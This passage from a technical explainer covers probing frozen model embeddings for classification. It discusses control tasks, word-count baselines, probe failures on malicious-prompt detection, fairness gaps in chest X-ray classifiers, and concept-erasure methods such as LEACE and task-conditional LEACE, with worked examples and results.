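of the 2ⁿ possible labelings. For 1,536 coordinates, the share falls to exactly half at 3,074 posts. The approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* shows how sudden the change is: linear classifiers can produce about 99.9% of the labelings of 2,900 posts but only about 1% of the labelings of 3,200. A perfect fit to several thousand posts would therefore mean something, but few charities can label that many.

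The penalty λ makes it harder for the probe to fit random labels, but the charity still needs to test the probe on posts left out of training to find out whether the fit to the real labels generalizes.

### Control tasks

Even unseen posts can give a misleading score if they share accidental features with the training posts. Suppose the charity collects equally many posts from two platforms, and 80% of the posts from one endorse violence but only 20% of those from the other. A probe that detected only the platform would have an AUROC of 0.80.

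Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe could score without the property of interest. They used part-of-speech tagging, where the probe marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

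Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network was much better at memorizing, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the vectors. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-task score.

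Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply random-label controls to whole sentences. Words recur in the test data, but a given post usually appears only once, so no probe could learn a random label for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) built its control around position in the text, which does recur. It used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead the model to a right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by about 0.27 AUROC on average.

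The charity can do the same with platforms by shuffling the labels within each one. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how common endorsements are on each platform. In the two-platform example, the control would score about 0.80, so a real probe that scored 0.83 would have learned little about the posts themselves.

A stricter test leaves out entire sources. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal a text's authorship, tested its probes only on groups of sources absent from their training data. The charity could train on all but one platform, test on the one left out, and repeat for each platform. It should do the same with attacks, since each has its own names and slogans.

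### Text-only baselines

A probe may also do no better than a classifier that counts words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common way to check. Each text becomes a list of word counts, in which words found in fewer texts count for more (TF-IDF). Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The researchers also tried pairs of neighboring words, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone. The character sequences made the best baseline in their tests, so it helps to try more than one.

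Probes don't always outperform simpler methods by much. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes beat word counts only modestly with activations from before the model had reasoned about the case, but did substantially better with activations from afterward. Unlike Didenko and colleagues, the researchers chose the layers using only the training data.

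If word counts do as well as the probe on new platforms, the charity should use the word counts. They take very little computation, a volunteer can inspect the weights, and no provider can withdraw them.

### A probe that nearly matched specialized classifiers

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tests roughly the charity's procedure on sentences from company reports and news articles. Three experts had labeled 2,000 sentences for each of the three ESG subjects (environmental, social and governance). The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of four open language models and combined the layers' scores with logistic regression. They also trained a logistic regression on the output of an embedding model, which is much closer to an API customer's setup. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each method classified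 correctly, using the best model for the probes and for the fine-tuned classifiers.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
| Probes on a language model's activations | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Classifiers fine-tuned for ESG | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

On environmental and social topics, the frozen vectors clearly helped, and access to activations added little beyond ordinary embeddings. A downstream party lost about one percentage point by not training a specialized model. On governance, word counts beat the embeddings and came within a percentage point of the best probe.

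The governance result also depends on the cutoff. The embeddings ranked the sentences better than word counts did, with an AUROC of 0.918 versus 0.894, but misclassified more of them at the cutoff used. This may be because Hazenoot and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight when training on the embeddings, which usually catches more of the rarer class but raises more false alarms. A user who cared mainly about overall accuracy could have moved the cutoff.

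The probes also beat the same language models' own yes-or-no answers, by 6.1 percentage points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that doesn't appear in the models' answers. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the prompt gave the model a short definition, while the probe learned from 1,000 examples of how the experts had applied theirs. This is encouraging for a party with its own values, because labels can convey a standard that is hard to put into a prompt. With only 100 labels, the probe was at least as accurate as the model's own answers in 8 of 12 combinations of model and subject, and with 250 labels in 11.

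The study's main weakness is that its training and test sentences came from the same collection. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) offers some evidence that probes can carry over to new data. Its probes were trained on artificial examples to detect high-stakes conversations, and they clearly outperformed a word-count classifier on separate evaluation datasets. However, these were attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each word's activation, and an embedding API doesn't supply the per-word activations they need.

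### Probes that learned the wrong thing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) got a much less favorable result with probes for malicious requests. They trained a linear-style classifier on a model's last-layer activations for one collection of harmless prompts and one of malicious prompts. It correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same two collections.

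They then tried malicious prompts from other collections. With Llama 3.1 70B and one of the training sets, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one new collection and 0.4% on another. These collections contained only malicious prompts, so the probe labeled nearly all of them harmless. The highest accuracy for any combination of model and training set was 43.4%.

A word-count classifier had done almost as well as the probes on the original collections, with 84% to 100% accuracy, which suggested that the probes might be relying on wording. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labeled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, the probes correctly labeled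 83% to 100% of them harmless.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied mainly on how the prompts were phrased. The rewording test is weaker evidence for this than the bread test, because all the reworded prompts were harmless. A probe that labeled any unfamiliar phrasing harmless would have passed, and the tests on new collections suggest that these probes tended to do this. Individual words also mattered. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

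The provider's vectors may still have contained the information the probes needed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were malicious, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Using a different layer or a small neural network hardly improved the probes' results. The training data seems the most likely cause of the failure. All the malicious examples came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so any difference in style between the two collections predicted the label perfectly.

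The charity would make the same mistake if it took endorsements from an extremist forum and condemnations from newspaper comments. It needs examples of both from every platform, including pairs of posts that use the same words, one to endorse and the other to condemn. It could also write a few dozen harmless posts in the style of endorsements, for example about a football match, and count how many the probe flags.

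Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, provide another test the charity could use. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements about the same subject. Some pairs differed only by the word "not". In others, they worded the safe statement independently, as with "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

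To measure whether a probe treated the two statements as opposites, the researchers multiplied its scores for the two statements when each was followed by "Yes", did the same for "No", and added the products to get an index. Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 for "Yes" give an index of about 0.20, which means that the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. Scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give about 0.77, which means that it accepts both. In the larger models, the index differed by 0.073 on average between the two ways of building pairs, but by 0.322 between "not" and "ttt". The probes responded more to real negation than to a change of wording.

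That result covers only models in which the probes separated harmful from safe statements reasonably well. Even among models with at least two billion parameters, the probes reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of the layers. The probes were also trained without labels, by finding a direction that gives opposite scores to a statement followed by "Yes" and the same statement followed by "No", so they measure a distinction the model already makes. The charity's probe is trained on labels and may behave differently, but the charity can test it with the same kinds of pairs, including the "ttt" control.

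### What a better classifier can repair

Research on chest X-rays gives clearer evidence of how much a downstream party can fix by changing what it builds on a frozen model, because the datasets are large, labeled and record each patient's sex, age and race. In 2023, Glocker and colleagues reported that classifiers built on a supplied chest X-ray model performed worse for some groups, including women and Black patients.

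Some problems are present before a hospital trains anything. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that compare an X-ray's vector with the vector of a short text naming a disease. Five of the six were better at detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in patients who already had a drain, which is a common treatment for it. The researchers hadn't trained a classifier, so the apparent reliance on drains must have come from the supplied models. A hospital that wanted to find untreated patients would be using these models on the cases where most of them did worse.

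*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more elaborate classifier on top of a frozen model narrows the performance gaps between groups. The researchers used Rad-DINO, which turns chest X-rays into vectors, and over 330,000 training images. The simplest classifier was linear and used only the final summary vector. The second put a small neural network between that vector and the linear classifier. The third used attention to combine the vectors that four of the model's layers produced for different parts of the image, and had about 38 million trainable parameters.

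Accuracy rose with each step for all eight labels. For pneumonia, the AUROC rose from 0.791 with the linear classifier to 0.812 with the small network and 0.855 with attention. For pneumothorax, it rose from 0.886 to 0.908 to 0.940. The provider's model evidently encoded much more about these diseases than a linear classifier could get from the final vector. A hospital that received only that vector through an API could have used the small network but not the attention method.

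More powerful classifiers did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Gupta and colleagues compared each group's AUROC with the overall figure, using test sets with groups of equal size and equal rates of each disease. Attention narrowed the gaps between racial groups for lung lesions but consistently widened the gaps across groups for pneumonia. Only the gaps between frontal and side views of the chest tended to shrink as the classifier became more powerful. The study used a single dataset, so the pattern for any one disease may not hold in another hospital.

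These comparisons also leave out the threshold. If the classifier gives one group lower scores overall, a single threshold can miss far more sick patients in that group than in the other, even when both groups have the same AUROC. A hospital can check for this with its own labeled images. If it finds a difference, it has to decide whether to use separate thresholds, which again depends on its values.

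Gupta and colleagues did not find that the gaps in diagnosis were largest where the vectors revealed the most about race. With attention over Rad-DINO's early layers, another classifier could identify patients' race with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. But the early layers produced some of the largest gaps. A hospital therefore can't assume that vectors containing less information about race will lead to fairer diagnoses.

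## Removing an unwanted attribute from an embedding

A hospital may want to remove race or sex from its vectors, even though less information about race doesn't reliably lead to fairer diagnoses. Then no classifier trained on those vectors can use that information, and the hospital doesn't have to check each new classifier for it. The charity might want to remove dialect for the same reason.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a test with 480 chest X-rays, in which a linear classifier on a frozen model's embeddings predicted patients' sex, age and race better than experienced radiologists could. Hospitals often can't retrain the model to fix this. For example, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examined a model that users could access only through an interface. They could still try concept erasure,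 which transforms the embeddings so that a specified class of predictors can no longer predict the attribute from them.

Erasing an attribute may also protect against sabotaged training labels. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings of lung scans from a model treated as a black box. A linear classifier could identify a patient's sex from them with an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers trained a small network to rebuild the embeddings while a competing network was trained to predict age and sex from the rebuilt versions, which lowered the AUROC for sex to 0.669. They then flipped the cancer labels of some or all of the men in the training data. With the original embeddings, the difference between men's and women's detection rates approached its maximum of 1. With the rebuilt embeddings, it never exceeded 0.046. This small difference doesn't show that the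 classifier still found cancers, since it could have missed them equally often in both sexes. An AUROC of 0.669 is also well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the researchers tested only linear classifiers.

### From one gender direction to many

Early work on erasure used word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that a popular embedding trained on news articles completed analogies with stereotypes like the one in their title. They found a gender direction *g*, of length 1, from differences such as "he" minus "she". They then replaced the vector *w* of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", with

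w − (w·g)g,

which removes the part of *w* that points along *g*.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that projecting out a gender direction mostly hid the bias. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly toward either gender and clustered their altered vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the change. A nonlinear classifier trained on the altered vectors of 1,000 gender-leaning words correctly predicted the original associations of 88.9% of 4,000 others. The projection had changed each word's position along one direction but had hardly changed its distances to other words, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

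Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used labels to find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after removing ten learned directions, but 80.7% after removing ten directions based on hand-picked word pairs. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

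Each round also discards a dimension that may contain something useful. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection, which removed the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. It also changed the words' nearest neighbors less.

### Why equal averages are enough

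*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It calls an attribute linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it has a lower average penalty than the best constant guess, for every convex penalty, including the log loss that logistic regression minimizes. In terms of V-information, linear predictors then have no usable information about the attribute. The paper proves that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector.

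Equal group averages guard the attribute because they prevent any linear predictor from doing better than a constant guess. Since the penalty is convex, a predictor's average penalty on a group is at least what it would be if every member were at the group's average (Jensen's inequality). When all groups have the same average, the predictor gives the same output at that average for every group, so always guessing that output does at least as well.

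Unequal averages always give a linear predictor something to work with. Suppose a share π of the patients are women, μ₁ is the women's average vector and μ₀ is the men's. Start logistic regression with all weights at zero and a constant guess of π. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights is

−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the averages differ, moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant guess isn't the best linear predictor.

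Guarding in this sense doesn't rule out guessing the attribute more often than chance. Suppose a one-coordinate embedding gives three women the values 1, 1 and −2, and three men −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of 0. But the rule "positive means a woman" is right for four of the six people. Fitting a logistic regression doesn't produce this rule because the two errors lie farther from the boundary and would raise the loss more than the four right answers would lower it.

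### Whiten, project, undo

Many transformations make the groups' averages equal, even crude ones like setting every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance, among those that are linear apart from a constant shift. For two groups, it has three steps.

1. Subtract the overall average μ and multiply by a matrix *W*, the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix. This is called whitening. Afterward, the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
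2. Find the direction *u*, of length 1, that points from one group's whitened average to the other's. Remove the part of each whitened vector that lies along *u*.
3. Multiply by the inverse of *W* to undo the whitening, and add μ back.

In one formula,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹u[u·W(x − μ)].

If some coordinates are redundant, *W* has no ordinary inverse, so LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead. For an attribute with *k* values, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 directions.

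Belrose and colleagues illustrate the result with four points, two in each group. The table shows the steps, with the coordinates in the two middle columns multiplied by √5 to avoid fractions.

| Group | Original | Whitened | After projection | Whitening undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
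| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Before removal, group A averages (0, 1) and group B averages (0, −1). Afterward, both average (0, 0). In this example, even a nonlinear classifier could not separate the groups, because each remaining position has one point from each group.

Setting the second coordinate to zero would also have made the averages equal, but moved the points by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. The first coordinate helps to predict the second but not the group. LEACE uses the correlation between the two coordinates to keep part of the second.

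Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a standard collection of short biographies labeled with gender and profession, embedded by the language model BERT. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. An existing profession classifier was right 77.3% of the time on the erased vectors, down from 79.3% on the originals. The gap between how often it correctly classified women's and men's professions, combined across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after the classifier was retrained on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap grew to 0.158. Someone who erases an attribute and then trains a classifier in the usual way may therefore lose much of the reduction in the gap.

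If a model's weights are open, its users can also erase an attribute from its activations while it runs. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE to each layer in turn, because a change at one layer alters the inputs to the next. When they erased part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on part-of-speech information.

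### Labels and new data

To fit LEACE, a party needs to know the attribute for a sample of inputs, but it doesn't need labels for the task. It can then apply the formula to inputs whose attribute it doesn't know. The charity, for example, would have to label the dialect of some posts but not of every new one. A hospital may already have records of patients' sex and age, but its records of race may be coarse or incomplete. If a party knows the attribute for every input, it can use a variant called Oracle LEACE, which shifts each group's vectors so that their average equals the overall average. This changes the vectors less, on average, than LEACE does.

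The guarantee applies only to the data used for fitting. New patients' averages will differ a little from those in the sample, and a few hundred labels give a poor estimate of an average with 1,536 coordinates. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested this on embeddings of celebrity photographs. A linear probe tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, a linear probe did slightly better than chance, and a small neural network still recovered the attribute.

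### A linear classifier with four answers

Even on the fitting data, a linear classifier with more than two possible answers can reveal a linearly guarded attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters. Suppose 100 posts lie at each of the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The posts at the first two points are written in dialect A, and those at the other two in dialect B. The posts in each dialect average (0, 0), so dialect is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing.

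Suppose each cluster is about a different topic, and the charity trains a linear classifier to sort posts by topic. The classifier can use each cluster's position as the weights for that topic and choose the topic with the highest score. A post at (1, 1) scores 2 for its own topic, −2 for the opposite cluster's topic and 0 for the other two. The classifier therefore labels every post correctly, and anyone who sees the topics can work out the dialects.

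Each of the four scores is linear, but choosing the highest is not. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the right topic a probability of about 78% with these weights. Tripling the weights raises that probability to 99.5%.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell also proved a more reassuring theorem for an attribute and a task that each have two values. It covers linear predictors that output only two fixed probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a boundary a vector falls. If such predictors can extract less than ε of usable information about the attribute from the vectors, they can also extract less than ε from a linear task classifier's yes-or-no answers. This is because any such predictor applied to those answers is equivalent to one applied to the vectors, so it can't do better than the best predictor for the vectors.

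In the example with three women and three men, ordinary logistic regression learns nothing about sex, but a task classifier that outputs yes for every positive value reveals the person's sex two times out of three. Predictors restricted to two probabilities can use the same boundary, so sex isn't guarded in the theorem's sense. LEACE only makes the averages equal, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the theorem's assumption holds.

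A hospital can check a related condition by measuring how accurately linear classifiers identify a patient's group. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier identifies the group with more than 50% + ε accuracy, then any linear yes-or-no classifier says yes to the two groups at rates that differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best possible accuracy is 52%, the rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. The groups must be equally large overall, but they can differ in size among sick patients.

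In experiments on the BERT biographies, the researchers used an earlier linear method to erase gender. Classifiers that chose between two professions then revealed little about gender, but the researchers could also train classifiers with four to eight labels to expose it, and their answers revealed almost all of the gender information. This is a worst case, and an ordinary profession classifier may reveal much less.

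### Nonlinear recovery

Anyone who feeds the erased vectors into a neural network, or shares them with someone who might, also needs protection against nonlinear predictors. This requires the groups to have the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can achieve this in general without damaging the vectors, unless the user knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

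Methods that try to match the groups' distributions can nearly succeed, but they remove varying amounts of other useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, first apply a version of LEACE and then search for a projection that makes the distributions as similar as possible. On the BERT biographies, a neural network's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, where guessing would get 53.5%. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, a much larger drop than the two points an existing linear classifier lost with LEACE.

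The same researchers tested removing dialect from embeddings of tweets, which is closer to the charity's problem. Two earlier methods that transform the vectors nonlinearly lowered accuracy at predicting dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. The data probably made this easier than usual, because happy and sad tweets were equally common in both dialects.

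These accuracies also depend on the networks that researchers use to look for the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes after earlier nonlinear methods, including one of the two tested on the tweets. Their method reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence between vectors and attribute in small steps meant to preserve information about the task. It kept more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. Less accuracy was lost with vectors from more capable language models, which separate the attribute from other information better. How much task accuracy a downstream party loses therefore depends partly on which model the provider supplies.

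### Erasing sex, race and age from chest X-rays

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested how linear erasure affects fairness and privacy, which people often expect the same remedy to improve. They embedded chest X-rays from 15,000 patients in the CheXpert dataset with frozen models and trained diagnostic classifiers on the vectors. They then used LEACE to remove sex, race and age group together, and repeated the tests. The table shows the AUROC of probes predicting each attribute before and after erasure, for the biomedical model BiomedCLIP and for RAD-DINO.

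| Attribute | BiomedCLIP, linear probe | BiomedCLIP, neural network | RAD-DINO, linear probe | RAD-DINO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| Race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| Sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

A neural network could identify patients' sex from RAD-DINO's vectors almost as well after erasure as before. Even the linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest this may be because they fitted LEACE to individual images but tested the probes on each patient's average vector.

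The measure of fairness was how often the classifiers reported "no finding" for patients who did have one. Each age group was compared with the largest, patients aged 60 to 80. With BiomedCLIP and a small neural network as the classifier, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher before erasure and 5.4 points higher afterward. With RAD-DINO, the same gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gaps for patients aged 40 to 60 also shrank. Erasure lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and about 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

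Other groups benefited less. For patients aged 80 and over, BiomedCLIP's rate went from 2.7 points below the comparison group's to 3.5 points above it. BiomedCLIP's gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true gap may not have changed. RAD-DINO's gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

The fairness results may not carry over directly to a working hospital. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on all the patients, including those in the test set, whereas a hospital would have to fit it on past patients and apply it to new ones. They ran the fairness comparison on only three random splits of one dataset, CheXpert, and the original gaps had a different pattern in a second dataset. Because they erased three attributes at once, the smaller age gaps can't be attributed to removing age information alone.

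Erasure did not improve privacy. The researchers tested whether an attacker could tell from a classifier's scores if a patient's images had been in its training data. They trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, and compared each patient's scores from the classifiers trained on that patient's images with scores from the rest. For RAD-DINO with a neural network, the attack's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. For BiomedCLIP with a linear classifier, it was 0.568 both before and after.

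The choice of classifier affected privacy much more. Replacing the neural network on RAD-DINO with a linear classifier lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic accuracy. Training the neural network for 5 passes through the data instead of 30 had about the same effect. A hospital can make both changes even if it receives only vectors.

Patients whose sex, race or age was easier to read from the vectors were not easier to identify as training patients. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation was close to zero. The patients most at risk of being identified tended to have unusual findings or vectors unlike anyone else's. A classifier can memorize these even if it can't tell the patients' sex.

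Encoding an attribute also differs from using it for a diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for linear classifiers in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. If a classifier has weights *w*, its average scores for women and men differ by w·(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of the two groups. Both groups get the same average score when *w* is perpendicular to μ₁ − μ₀, even if the averages are far apart and the embeddings encode sex strongly. In Askari and Golnari's tests, RAD-DINO encoded sex almost perfectly, yet the gap in missed findings between women and men was near zero even before erasure.

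## Erasing an attribute that is correlated with the task

LEACE gives an attribute's groups the same average vector, regardless of the task the vectors will be used for. If the attribute is correlated with the task, this can remove information the task needs and still leave the attribute easy to detect.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines this with the example of a hospital that shares X-ray embeddings so that others can train pneumothorax classifiers. The embeddings also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, and the hospital would rather not disclose its patients' treatment history. The data are 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts marked both pneumothorax and chest tubes.

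| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

### What the diagnosis already reveals

We can guess whether an image shows a tube from the diagnosis, without seeing its vector. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. If we pair a random image with a tube and a random image without one, ranking them by diagnosis puts the image with the tube first in 0.88 × 0.89, or about 78%, of cases. In another 20% the diagnoses are the same, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.89. In general it is 1/2 + *a*/2, where *a* is the difference between the two rates, here 0.77.

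The researchers call this kind of guessing imputation. The hospital can't prevent it while sharing diagnoses, but it can try to reduce conditional leakage, which is what the vectors reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. To measure this leakage, the researchers computed an attacker's AUROC separately for images with and without pneumothorax and averaged the two, weighted by the number of pairs. The 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax supply slightly more than half the pairs, so the measure depends heavily on a small group.

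An attack that scores above 0.886 must be using more than the diagnosis, but a lower score doesn't prove that the vectors reveal only the diagnosis. After the researchers applied LEACE to RAD-DINO's vectors, the best attack on the vectors alone scored 0.804. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew that diagnosis could still pick out those with tubes, with an AUROC of 0.771. This isn't apparent from the overall score because about 80% of its pairs compare patients with different diagnoses.

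### Why the two goals conflict

The hospital might want tube status to be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis. A short calculation shows that meeting both conditions would remove any linear signal for the diagnosis.

Take any weighted sum of the coordinates as a score. If tube status is guarded within each diagnosis, the average score is some number g₁ for patients with pneumothorax, with or without a tube, and g₀ for patients without pneumothorax. The averages for the two tube groups are then

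- with a tube: 0.88g₁ + 0.12g₀
- without a tube: 0.11g₁ + 0.89g₀

They differ by 0.77(g₁ − g₀). Overall guarding requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. If that holds for every weighted sum, the vectors contain no linear information about pneumothorax. With other data, *a* replaces 0.77, so the conflict disappears only if the attribute and the task are unassociated.

LEACE guarantees overall guarding, so it has to lower the scores of patients with tubes relative to everyone else. Suppose that pneumothorax raises the score by *s* in both tube groups. The groups' average scores match only if LEACE lowers the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77*s*. A treated pneumothorax then scores 0.23*s* above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. An untreated pneumothorax scores 1.77*s* above an image with a tube and no pneumothorax, but this wider gap hardly affects the diagnostic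 AUROC, because such pairs make up 0.6% of the pairs it compares, while the pairs whose gap shrinks make up 39%.

The hospital can estimate this loss before it erases anything. The estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in all four groups. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 within each tube group would then have an AUROC of only Φ(0.23 × 1.28), or about 0.62, at telling treated pneumothoraxes from images with neither condition. (Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.90.) On the real X-rays, this kind of estimate predicted that pairs with different tube status would lower the diagnostic AUROC by 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

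Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If the vectors alone reveal nothing about the tube but something about the diagnosis, they must reveal something about the tube to a person who knows the diagnosis. This can happen even when the tube and the diagnosis are independent. Suppose half the patients have a pneumothorax and half have a tube. A coordinate that is 1 when exactly one of them is present reveals nothing about the tube by itself, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out whether the patient has a tube.

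### Erasing within each diagnosis

The direction that LEACE removes mixes two differences. Patients with tubes look different from other patients with the same diagnosis, and they are also more likely to have a pneumothorax. Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, targets only the first difference:

1. Whiten the vectors, as in LEACE.
2. Among patients with pneumothorax, find the direction from the average vector without a tube to the average with one. Do the same among patients without pneumothorax.
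3. Remove both directions from every vector and undo the whitening.

As with LEACE, the hospital needs labels only to fit the formula, but here it needs them for both the tube and the diagnosis. On the fitting data, tube status is linearly guarded within each diagnosis. The remaining linear association between the vectors and tube status is the part the diagnosis accounts for.

The table gives AUROCs for new patients, using RAD-DINO's vectors.

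| | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube overall, from vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, with almost the same conditional leakage. The last row includes what the diagnosis itself reveals, so a hospital that checked only that row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more.

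LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance mostly on treated patients. On the original vectors, the classifier distinguished treated pneumothoraxes from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.886 for untreated ones. This gap fits the reliance on drains that Sourget and colleagues reported. LEACE reversed the gap, with AUROCs of 0.614 for treated and 0.808 for untreated cases. TC-LEACE gave higher AUROCs than LEACE for both groups, at 0.887 for treated and 0.854 for untreated cases.

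The hospital's choice of method matters much less to a recipient who trains a neural network, because the recipient loses only about 0.02 either way. But neither method stops an attacker from recovering the attribute with a neural network. The results were similar for two other embedding models.

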